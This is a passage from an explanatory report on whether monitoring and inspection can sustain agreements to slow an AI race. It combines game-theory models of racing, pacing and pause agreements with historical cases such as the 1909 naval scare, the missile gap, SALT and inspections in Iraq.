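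Fifteen years sounds easy to beat, but it assumes that each firm is sure the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops, whatever happens. For states, one might think of a government that wants supremacy at any price. The outcome then depends on trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

- With low trust, both firms race in every equilibrium until disaster strikes.
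- With intermediate trust, rational firms may both stop at once, but they may also both race forever. Neither is willing to stop first.
- With high trust, stopping first can be worthwhile. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the highest possible probability of this falls with the square of the odds that a firm is rational.

### Why faster detection can make things worse

Sufficiently fast detection makes it easier for firms to stop racing. But faster detection also means that a firm loses less by continuing to race until it is sure its rival has stopped. If both firms wait for that proof, neither will stop.

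The paper illustrates this with odds of 0.09 that a firm is rational, or about an 8% chance. Its formulas give the following values for each course of action, in multiples of a firm's current yearly profit and again taking a unit of time to be a year:

| Average lag | Stop at once, as a rational rival also does | Race until sure that a rational rival has stopped | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Race forever against a rival who does the same |
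|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a three-year lag, waiting for proof is so slow and dangerous that a firm does better to stop immediately if it expects a rational rival to do the same. With a one-year lag, waiting becomes the better choice (1.65 against 1.51), so an understanding that both will stop immediately no longer holds. Stopping first is also worse than racing forever, so every equilibrium ends in disaster, even though the firms can see each other much better than before. With a six-month lag, stopping first becomes slightly better than racing forever, so one firm can stop and the other can follow.

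The improvement at six months is modest. Just above the threshold, under the paper's formula, two rational firms could still race forever with a probability of up to 90%. Even instant detection would only lower that maximum to 30% at the same level of trust. If the chance that a rival is rational were below about 5%, no speed of detection would help.

These percentages are low because the race in the example is extremely dangerous, with a disaster rate of one a year while it lasts. If the rate were 0.6 a year and the lag one year, the minimum trust that could prevent certain disaster would rise from 11% to 25%. Governments that take the danger less seriously would need to trust each other more.

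A state that waits for proof might keep every data centre running until satellites showed that its rival's had shut down. A treaty could set a date for both to stop, but each would still be tempted to wait a few weeks to see whether the other did. Governments could try to reduce that temptation by placing inspectors in both countries before the date, so that each side would know immediately if the other kept going. The model doesn't include such an arrangement, because its firms learn only that a rival has stopped and can't punish it for stopping late.

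### Pacing and hidden progress

A government that slows AI down can usually speed it up again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh therefore let each firm choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race) and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, below 1. Disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle. Two firms can avoid all danger by pacing, meaning that both advance at speed *g*.

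Whether they will do so depends on how dangerous racing is. Let *a* be the rate at which a firm's profits grow when it advances at full speed, and *b* the rate at which its rival's full-speed progress reduces them. The paper combines the risks along the path of a race into a single disaster rate and compares it with two thresholds:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), the firms can't sustain pacing, because racing together is more profitable even after allowing for disaster.
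- Between that and (1 − *g*)*a*, both pacing and racing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*a*, pacing is still an equilibrium but all-out racing is not, since a firm would rather slow down even if its rival didn't.

With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research sped up to *g* = 0.8, the thresholds would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Faster safety work therefore makes pacing possible at lower levels of danger, because the firms have less speed to give up.

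In the middle range, the threat of a race can keep both firms pacing. Each paces as long as neither has broken away, and both race forever if one does. The paper proves that this works whenever both prefer permanent pacing to a permanent race. However, when one firm starts ahead and safety isn't too far behind, the leader in the paper's pacing equilibrium waits while the other races to catch up. American politicians would probably find that arrangement hard to accept.

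All this assumes that each firm can see how far the other has got. If new models stay hidden for a fixed time before their release, a firm that stops pacing can build up a lead of

lag × (1 − *g*)

before its rival knows anything. With a six-month lag and *g* = 0.5, the cheat makes six months' worth of full-speed progress while its rival makes three, so it gains a lead of three months. If the rival then races at full speed too, the gap never closes.

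Pacing can work with a much longer lag when the danger is greater. With *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and the discount rate from one of the paper's examples, the longest workable lag is about 0.6 units of time at a constant disaster rate of 0.9, but only about 0.09 at a rate of 0.6. At a rate of 1 or more, pacing can work with any lag, because a firm wouldn't want to race even if nobody could see it racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing independent evaluators inside companies to shorten the lag, much as Amodei has proposed.

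Both models are about firms that care only about profits. Fudenberg and Koh suggest in footnotes that their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they don't work out how. States also care about their security, and may use force if they think they are losing. In the one-off game between states by Roussel and colleagues, if the leader fears disaster enough and the trailing state doesn't, the leader pauses and the other races to overtake it. Seeing this happen would help the leader only if it could respond in time.

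### Why a pause may get harder to keep

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models two countries, one of which is six months ahead of the other in AI. Both agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while they continue safety research. To find out how much time a government would have to respond to cheating, Gan asks how long the follower would take to reach the leader's frozen level if it secretly started again.

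If the leader pauses, the follower takes twelve months to close a six-month lead. Before the pause, 81% of the follower's progress came from ideas that spread from the leader. As the follower catches up, it has less left to learn and has to rely on its own slower research. The response window is these twelve months minus any time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

The time a secret project would need to catch up shrinks during the pause, even if nobody cheats and the gap in capability stays the same. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips, so that compute doubles every six months and a project that begins later has more computing power. Such a project would need 8.61 months if it began a year into the pause and 5.74 months if it began after two years. A government that watched only its rival's AI models would not see this change.

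To find out when the agreement fails, Gan gives each country these payoffs:

- 2.5 if both comply
- 3.2 if it cheats and the other country doesn't respond in time
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other advances

Let *q* be the chance that monitors catch a cheat within the response window. The other country would then restart, and both would get 1.0. Cheating is therefore worth 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*) on average, which is no more than 2.5 if *q* is at least 32%. The monitors can miss most cheats, as long as they catch at least 32% within the window. If findings come at random at an average rate of *m* a month, the chance of at least one finding in *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when *m* × *w* is 0.383.

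Monitoring also reduces each country's benefit from the agreement by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. So *m* can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The shortest window that satisfies both conditions is 0.383 divided by 0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's window falls to this length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the loss from monitoring good enough to deter cheating would exceed the gain from cooperating.

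Changing the terms moves the date a long way:

| Terms | Shortest workable catch-up time (months) | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 6.89 | Month 18.9 |
| Leader needs a month to restart | 7.89 | Month 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | Month 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research | 5.44 | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | Month 31.8 |
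| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | It can't begin |

Matching safety research helps by making a pause safer and so more valuable. Gan lowers the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the payoff from complying to 2.6. The last date for cheaper monitoring, month 31.8, only marks where the model stops applying. Only 4.2 months of the pause would then remain, so the leader would restart on schedule before a secret project could catch up. None of these dates comes close to the five-year pause in Plan A.

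When countries are more evenly matched, the follower catches up sooner. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. In that case, an agreement couldn't begin at Gan's main monitoring cost, but it could if monitoring cost half as much. This matters for the United States and China, whose released models look fairly close, although Gan's result depends on compute as well as capability.

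These numbers are illustrative. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on control of AI, and the six-month lead and twelve-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The model also treats it as decisive if the follower passes the leader's frozen level, but in the paper's own simulation, a follower that did this at the start of the pause would still lose the race, because the leader would restart after 36 months and reach the most advanced AI first. The general point is more secure than the dates. As long as chips accumulate, a secret project can move faster, so monitoring has to improve for an agreement to last. The two countries could instead limit the growth of their compute, since that growth shortens the window in the model.

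Deterring cheating also takes much less monitoring than stopping a country that cheats anyway. A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but 68% of any secret projects that were attempted would still succeed. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, more than three times what either country would pay for.

The most important omission is the security a country loses when inspectors learn its secrets or weaknesses. Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses, but not this loss. If the loss rose with the amount of monitoring and was as large as the resources used, the total would be twice Gan's figure, and no agreement could begin in the main example.

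### Responding to a breach

Detection deters a state only if being caught has bad consequences. In Gan's model and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the consequence is a new race. A government can restart the race without a court or allies, but doing so brings back the danger that led it to make the agreement. The leader in Gan's model is willing to restart because it values racing at 1.0 and waiting at only 0.6.

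That willingness disappears if racing is dangerous enough. In the scenario behind Gan's model, a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. When Gan adds the scenario's risks to the game, the leader would at first rather let the follower go ahead than join such a race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, until the leader's threat to resume racing becomes credible after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, the response window is too short. So the threat may fail when governments have the most reason to want a pause.

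Sanctions would punish a state that cheated without speeding up anybody's AI. In the monthly prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of more than 1 point each time a state raced would make slowing its better choice whatever its rival did. But trade sanctions often take a long time to hurt, and in Gan's main example an agreement needs a window of only about seven months. Some of that time would pass before anyone discovered the breach. A government that expected superintelligence to make up for its losses might accept them for that long.

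A faster and more dangerous response is sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that a state could disable a rival's project if it saw the rival making a destabilizing bid for superintelligence, and that fear of this could hold both sides back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They deny advocating attacks. They describe MAIM as a form of deterrence that "may soon exist between major powers" whether or not anyone wants it, and say governments should try to keep it stable.

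*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such attacks might escalate. A government could start by launching cyberattacks or secretly corrupting a rival's model, then destroy data centres or chip factories and suppliers. The report cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, and later cyberattacks by the United States and Israel on Iran's programme and by the United States on North Korea's. These cases show that states do sabotage technology they fear. But they are poor evidence that the threat of sabotage can restrain two equally powerful states, because the Allies were already at war with Germany, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States.

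MAIM also depends on transparency, whether voluntary or not. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to sabotage it. Without that visibility, a state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. But what inspectors learned about a data centre could also help an attacker, so governments would have a reason to keep inspectors out.

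Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), accept that mutual deterrence has an advantage over racing, because both states slow down. Their first objection is that deterrence risks military escalation. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat physical attacks as a last resort, but a state can't be sure its rival will answer a cyberattack only with another cyberattack.

They also object that AI could improve surveillance and computer security so much that neither side could secretly sabotage the other's projects. Deterrence would then rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. Plan A's kill switches are meant to avoid this. Without these or a similar safeguard, a government that discovered a forbidden project might have to either tolerate it or attack another nuclear power.

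## Did seeing the rival's weapons slow earlier arms races?

Governments were counting each other's warships, bombers and missiles long before anyone worried about AI, usually without permission. Many of the records are now open, so historians can compare what a government believed about its rival with what the rival was building.

Claims that openness calms an arms race often conflate three outcomes: fewer false alarms, fewer wars and fewer weapons. A government that sees its rival more clearly may have fewer false alarms but still fight as many wars and build as many weapons.

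### The naval scare of 1909

Much of Germany's naval build-up before the First World War was public. Navy laws of 1898 and 1900 set out plans for a fleet with two large warships for every three of Britain's. Later laws raised construction to three large ships a year in 1906 and four in 1908, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). British officials read these laws and followed the debates in the German parliament. British officers toured the works of Krupp, which made most of the German navy's heavy guns.

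The panic was about the small part of Germany's shipbuilding that was hidden. In the autumn of 1908 the British Admiralty learned that Germany had quietly promised contracts for large ships about six months early. It assumed that ships begun early would also enter service early, so it raised its forecast of Germany's dreadnoughts, the newest and most powerful type of warship, from 13 to 17 by the spring of 1912. It thought 21 possible, while Britain would have 18.

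Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows that the reports were right about the basic facts, though some politicians dismissed them as contractors' gossip. A German newspaper had reported the early orders, and the British naval attaché in Berlin confirmed them. Trevor Dawson, an arms company executive who spied for the Admiralty, went to a shipyard in Danzig. When it refused to let him in, he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw the beginnings of a battleship that nobody was supposed to have ordered yet. In March 1909 Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German building programme, admitted that he had promised two contracts early. He said he had wanted a better price and still expected delivery 36 months after the official date.

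That was also true. Neither ship entered service early, and Germany had only 10 dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912. After seeing Germany's superb shipyards and gun factories, Admiralty officers had wrongly concluded that it could complete a battleship in little more than two years. Large ships actually took 36 to 40 months because of the German navy's cumbersome purchasing rules and late deliveries of armor plate, which the officers had not seen.

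The Admiralty also had an innocent explanation for the early start almost from the beginning. A departing attaché later wrote that he had told his superiors in August 1908 about the Germans' wish to keep their shipyard workers employed. But Tirpitz had previously denied ordering ships ahead of schedule, so when he told the truth about delivery dates, nobody in London would rely on it. Admiral Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, wrote that "we must have a large margin against lying". A Foreign Office official thought the important thing was what the Germans "can do when the need arises".

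Britain ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908 and eight in 1909. Some ministers had thought four would be enough in 1909, so the false alarm probably added several ships to the race. The race continued after the alarm proved false. By the outbreak of war in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction and Germany had 26. 1914-1918-online describes Britain's victory as clear almost from the start, but German naval leaders struggled to accept it. Talks on limiting the fleets failed because neither government would agree to anything that put it at a disadvantage.

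Better information could have prevented the panic of 1909, but it could hardly have settled the underlying quarrel, which both governments understood quite well. Germany wanted a fleet strong enough to pressure Britain, and Britain was determined not to let it have one.

### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, grew out of fear of a bomb that Germany never came close to building. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs. By 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. German physicists continued with a modest research effort but never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The Americans didn't know this and built whole towns for their project, which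 employed more than 100,000 people at its height.

In November 1944, the Alsos mission, an Allied intelligence team that followed the advancing armies, captured the papers of a leading German physicist in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Alsos kept searching until the spring of 1945 to make sure.

The American project continued at full speed. It tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. Rotblat left the project at the end of 1944 because the reason for it had gone, but almost nobody followed him. In his memoir *Alsos* (1947), Goudsmit recalled telling an army officer it was wonderful that the United States wouldn't have to use its bomb, and the officer replying that if they had such a weapon, they would use it.

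By then the project had other purposes. The war against Japan continued, and the government had spent nearly two billion dollars. Some officials were also thinking about the next rival. Rotblat remembered General Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Secrecy also played a part, since few people working on the project learned what Alsos had found.

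The same information might have made more difference in 1939 or 1940, before the project had acquired money, staff and new aims. Einstein's later regret suggests it would have mattered at least to him. This is a reason to doubt that a discovery about a rival would stop an AI race if it came late.

The Soviet Union could see the American project quite well. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and their first bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy. In this case, transparency revealed a real threat to the Soviet Union and helped it match the American weapon.

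### The bomber and missile gaps

Twice in the 1950s, many Americans came to believe the Soviet Union was overtaking them in the means of delivering nuclear weapons. The first scare began with a 1955 air display, where the Soviets apparently flew the same 10 heavy bombers past the reviewing stand more than once in different formations. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. Since some of any air force's planes are always under repair, that implied a fleet of up to 40. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* traces a series of overestimates of Soviet bomber production to this display.

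American U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet territory in July 1956. Their photographs showed far fewer bombers than expected, and fears of a "bomber gap" faded. But the United States kept building bombers, and had made 744 B-52s by the time the last one left the factory in 1962. Even in October 1972, the Soviet Union had only 195 heavy bombers and tankers, according to a declassified document on the website The Black Vault.

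The "missile gap" followed. After the launch of Sputnik, Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles like sausages. U-2 pictures gave President Eisenhower reasons to doubt him, but they covered only part of the Soviet Union, and he couldn't publish them without admitting to the flights. Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960, which ended those flights. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in that year's presidential election.

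Corona, the first successful American spy satellite programme, took over. Its satellites photographed the ground on film and dropped the film back to Earth. The first 12 attempts failed, and success came in August 1960 (*Satellites, Spy* tells the story briefly). Over the next year, American estimates of the number of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) ready for launch fell sharply:

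| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs on launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| US Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| US Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |

The 1960 figures come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the last from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department later published. The latter document attributes the change to "new information." The true number was probably even lower, about half a dozen, so the Air Force had overestimated it by a factor of at least eight. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, didn't think the Air Force had lied. He said in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that it had misread very limited data.

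The United States knew by September 1961 that it was well ahead. It went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 54 larger Titan missiles and 656 missiles on submarines by 1967. The pictures may have kept the force from growing even larger. The general in charge of American bombers and missiles had pressed for 10,000 Minutemen, as Gresham recounts for the Warfare History Network. But McNamara had other reasons to refuse, including the cost.

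McNamara explained the build-up in his speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967). The Soviets had few missiles in 1961, but they had the factories to make many more. He could not know whether they would, so he planned for the worst plausible case. He conceded that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. The Foreign Office had reasoned similarly in 1909. Corona photographs could show how many missiles stood on launchers, but not what a government planned to do over the next five years.

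The Soviet Union's nuclear weakness became public in October 1961, when an American official announced that the United States had the stronger force. This ended Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet strength, and many historians think he sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly to catch up quickly. His successors caught up more slowly, and the CIA's estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers rose from between 205 and 235 for mid-1964 to 1,527 for October 1972.

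American analysts now tended to underestimate future Soviet forces instead. According to CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, their projections in the 1960s were generally too low because they did not realize how much Soviet leaders were willing to sacrifice to match the United States. Projections were more accurate for the near future than for several years ahead. Satellites had largely corrected mistakes about existing forces, but both sides continued to build weapons.

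### How satellites made limits checkable

Satellites contributed more after the United States and the Soviet Union had both built large forces. In May 1972 the two countries signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One froze the number of missile launchers on each side. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two small missile defense sites.

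Each country would check the other by "national technical means", a deliberately vague term for equipment that a state operates itself from outside the other's territory. This meant mainly satellites, but also radars and listening stations. Neither country had to admit inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's equipment, so blinding or attacking a satellite would break the agreement. They also promised not to hide weapons to defeat verification.

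The Soviet Union insisted that spying from space was illegal until 1963, when it tacitly dropped the objection, perhaps because its own satellites were improving. Lindley (2006), in *Promoting Peace with Information*, therefore argues that SALT added only a little transparency. The satellites came first, and the agreements gave them legal protection. He also thinks the United States and the Soviet Union could agree only because their forces had become roughly equal, so a limit would no longer lock either into second place.

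The limits of satellite counting shaped what the agreements covered. Satellites could easily photograph a missile silo, but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. SALT I put no limit on multiple warheads, mainly because the United States was ahead in that technology and wanted to exploit its lead. By 1975 the United States had put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles, which added 1,100 warheads without any new launchers. The launcher race had slowed, but the competition had moved to warheads that satellites could not count.

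SALT II, signed in 1979, dealt with this through a counting rule. Once a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying them. Each side also had to give some aircraft and cruise missiles visible differences so that its rival could tell them apart by satellite. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, but both countries generally kept to it until 1986.

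The ABM Treaty is the best evidence that visibility helped slow the building of missile defenses. The large radars that a national missile defense needs take years to build and are hard to hide, so each side could be fairly sure it would notice a breach in time. The United States shut its only site in 1976, and the Soviet Union kept a single system around Moscow. American satellites found a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia in 1983, but detection didn't bring a quick remedy, because the Soviet government denied until 1989 that the radar was a violation.

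Lindley finds it easy to imagine a far worse arms race without these agreements, and thinks their main benefit was to make the future more predictable. That would have addressed McNamara's problem, because each side could use a launcher limit to help predict the other's forces over the next five years, if it could verify compliance. But we can't know what would have happened in the 1970s without SALT, and better relations may have produced both the agreements and the restraint.

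### Did watching prevent wars?

Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, tested whether reconnaissance satellites make war less likely by comparing high-casualty militarized disputes between pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. Such disputes were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or its target had reconnaissance satellites, and especially when both did. They report in a summary for the Lowy Institute that the result holds after allowing for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

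Their explanation is that satellites make surprise attacks difficult. An army preparing a large invasion has to gather troops and vehicles in the open, and its commanders know that the other side is probably watching. Satellites also remain useful when everybody knows about them, because a government can arrest a spy it discovers but can't easily stop a satellite from passing overhead. An advantage that both sides can see tends to affect their bargaining, so the weaker side may make concessions before anyone fights.

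In January 2022 the two political scientists applied this to Ukraine in an article for Good Authority. Satellite pictures had exposed the Russian build-up on the border, and they suggested that President Putin might hesitate because of how large an invasion Russia would need without surprise. They also cautioned that satellites can show a state's actions but not its intentions. Russia invaded the following month. One war doesn't refute a statistical tendency, and the advance warning probably helped Ukraine prepare, but the invasion shows that exposure can do little to stop a government that is willing to attack in full view.

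The study's data make it hard to separate the effect of reconnaissance satellites from that of nuclear weapons, because so few states had either. The first two countries with the satellites also had the largest nuclear arsenals, and fear of nuclear war is an obvious reason why they avoided fighting each other. The study also measures bloodshed rather than armament, and two states can avoid war for decades while building thousands of missiles, as the superpowers did after 1961.

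Lindley's main evidence comes from five detailed case studies. One is the Concert of Europe, the system of meetings through which the great powers handled crises after 1814. The others are United Nations peacekeeping missions in Cyprus, the Golan Heights, Namibia and Cambodia. In each case, he traced who learned what and rated how much the information changed what people did.

Information reduced unwarranted fears most in Namibia and Cambodia, where Lindley rates the effect as moderate to strong. Some Cambodian voters believed that pencils in the polling stations contained radio beacons that would reveal how they had voted. The UN corrected such rumors by radio, and 90% of voters turned out. Lindley rates the effect as moderate to weak in Cyprus and the Golan Heights. Israel and Syria already knew a lot about each other's forces. The two sides in Cyprus distrusted each other so deeply that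 UN observers sometimes couldn't convince them that a fortification was only being repaired.

The Concert of Europe rates lowest for calming fears, although its openness did help to end crises. During a dispute over Poland and Saxony in January 1815, Austria, Britain and France formed a secret alliance against Russia and Prussia. The British foreign minister told the Tsar about it the next day, and Russia then made Prussia back down. The disclosure prevented a war by posing a credible threat rather than by reassuring anyone.

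Lindley concludes that transparency reduces fear only within a fairly narrow "Goldilocks zone", where rivals misunderstand each other but are not too suspicious to believe a correction. The United States and China could misunderstand a lot about each other's AI, so new information could be useful. But both also have powerful intelligence services and tend to expect the worst, which Lindley's cases suggest would make reassurance difficult.

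### Can ships and missiles stand in for software?

The famous arms races are a biased sample. If two rivals saw each other's weapons, found nothing alarming and relaxed, historians would probably not call it an arms race. The naval race and the missile race may therefore make openness look less effective than it is. SALT has the opposite bias, because the two governments chose to limit things they could already count, at a time when both wanted an agreement. Its success is weak evidence about weapons that are harder to see or rivals that are less ready to stop.

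Outsiders can also count some parts of AI. A large data centre and its power supply are as visible from above as Krupp's new workshops were to visiting officers. But seeing the workshops misled the Admiralty, because it knew how much Germany was able to build and had to guess how much it would build and how fast. Similarly, a photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the chips inside are being used for training or inference.

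An AI model is like the warheads inside a missile's nose cone, but in some ways harder to monitor. Someone has to build each warhead, and it stays with its missile, whereas a developer can copy a model in hours and improve it without changing anything visible. A treaty could borrow the SALT II counting rule and treat every data centre able to train a frontier model as if it were training one. Ordinary commercial computing would then count against a country's limit, which its companies would surely resist.

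Satellite images also go out of date faster for AI than they did for missiles. In the 1960s, a photograph several months old was still a good guide to the Soviet missile force because new silos took a long time to dig. A secret AI project might need only several months to catch up, as in Gan's model.

Private companies now sell satellite pictures that only governments once had, so a government may no longer be able to keep an alarming discovery to itself. Another article in Good Authority describes how commercial images revealed Chinese missile sites, and argues that such publicity leaves leaders less freedom in how they respond. Eisenhower couldn't use his secret pictures to calm the public, whereas a president who learned of a suspicious data centre from the newspapers might face public demands for a response before anyone had established what the building was for.

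## Why have states so rarely accepted inspection?

The superpowers could limit missile silos because satellites could count them. Many other weapons are harder to see from above, and checking those requires letting in foreign inspectors, which governments have usually refused to do. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) calls arms control of any kind "the exception rather than the rule", partly because states most need it when they distrust each other.

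States have rarely accepted inspection, even though inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that even a state that intends to keep its promise usually has something to hide, though not what the inspectors are looking for.

### Enough access, but not too much

An inspector who visits a military base to look for banned missiles also sees its guards, its radars and how many of its planes can fly. The inspector's government could use that knowledge to attack the base. Any deal must therefore give inspectors enough access that a state would expect to be caught cheating, but reveal so little else that the inspecting state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. This tension is called the transparency–security trade-off.

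In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret while another watches it. The first state's decision depends on these quantities:

- λ (lambda) is the chance that a secret project succeeds in a given period.
- τ (tau) is the chance that monitors catch a project that hasn't succeeded yet.
- *k* is what the project costs.
- *G* is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than if the deal collapsed.
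- *S* is the most that the other state can offer as a reward for complying. It comes from what both save by avoiding an arms race or a war.

A cheat loses the reward if monitors find the project, or if the project succeeds and everyone notices the new weapons. If we ignore the discount on future payoffs, the state will comply when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Suppose λ is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. The right side is then 5 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so monitors need at least a 44% chance of catching the project in each period. If λ rises to 0.15, they need at least a 76% chance. Monitors must therefore watch much more closely for weapons that a state can build quickly.

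If spies and satellites can detect enough on their own, no state has to admit inspectors. Otherwise the first state has to allow access, and its own safety limits how much. If it can safely allow enough access for a 60% chance of detection, a deal is possible when λ is 0.1 but not when it is 0.15. If it can safely allow only enough for a 35% chance, no level of access will satisfy both governments at either value of λ.

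In the model, if inspections revealed cheating and nothing else, two states could always make a deal, however tempting the forbidden weapon was. The inspecting state might still respond too slowly to a breach, but it would have been just as slow without a deal, so it would lose nothing by making one. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

### The interwar years and Iraq

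The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one, as it had in 1908 when its informants noticed Germany's early orders.

The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, and conscription gave countries large reserves of trained men, so only inspectors could have checked such limits. Coe and Vaynman think inspections would have worked, because even the French admitted that Allied supervision of Germany after the First World War had been effective. They may be too optimistic, since by the mid-1920s Germany was secretly training pilots in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors could not see them.

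Britain refused inspections mainly because its forces were weak. The Admiralty warned that some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. The minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". He and his colleagues also worried that their ally France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany, might discover that the promise was worth little. American officials feared that Japan would learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines.

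In Iraq, inspection threatened the ruler himself. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors had to confirm that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq hid much of this work until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. By 1996 it had suspended the programmes, planning to resume them when sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office.

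Saddam's palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible both for hiding the weapons programmes and for protecting him from assassins. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took Iraq's obstruction of the inspections as proof that Saddam still had weapons.

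Under the model of strategic ambiguity, Saddam's behavior was instead a bluff to deter his enemies. Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation, citing research by Gregory Koblentz. If Saddam was bluffing, better inspectors would not have helped, but if he feared for his life, he might have admitted inspectors he was sure had no link to the CIA.

Coe and Vaynman's further claim that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off is doubtful. Inspectors returned in November 2002, entered the palaces and found no chemical, biological or nuclear arsenal, but the United States still invaded in March 2003.

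### How technology changes the problem

Some weapons are much easier to inspect than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of 24 military technologies, explains this with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how many other secrets inspectors might learn.

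| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian use** | Long-range missiles since about 1970. Best prospects for a deal. | Warships, aircraft, tanks. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict where inspectors can go. |
| **Hard to tell** | Nuclear materials, chemical weapons. States may accept intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities. | Biotechnology since 1953, drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". |

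A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need to go inside. But such plants are isolated from most other military work. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet citizens working as international inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They didn't think the visits would expose their army, and they saw an advantage in showing Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

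Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to verify a proposed missile freeze in 1964, and the Soviet Union refused. Later, missiles went into underground silos while space rockets stayed on large surface pads. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the later success of SALT, whereas Vaynman and Volpe credit the change in the missiles. The two changes happened at about the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

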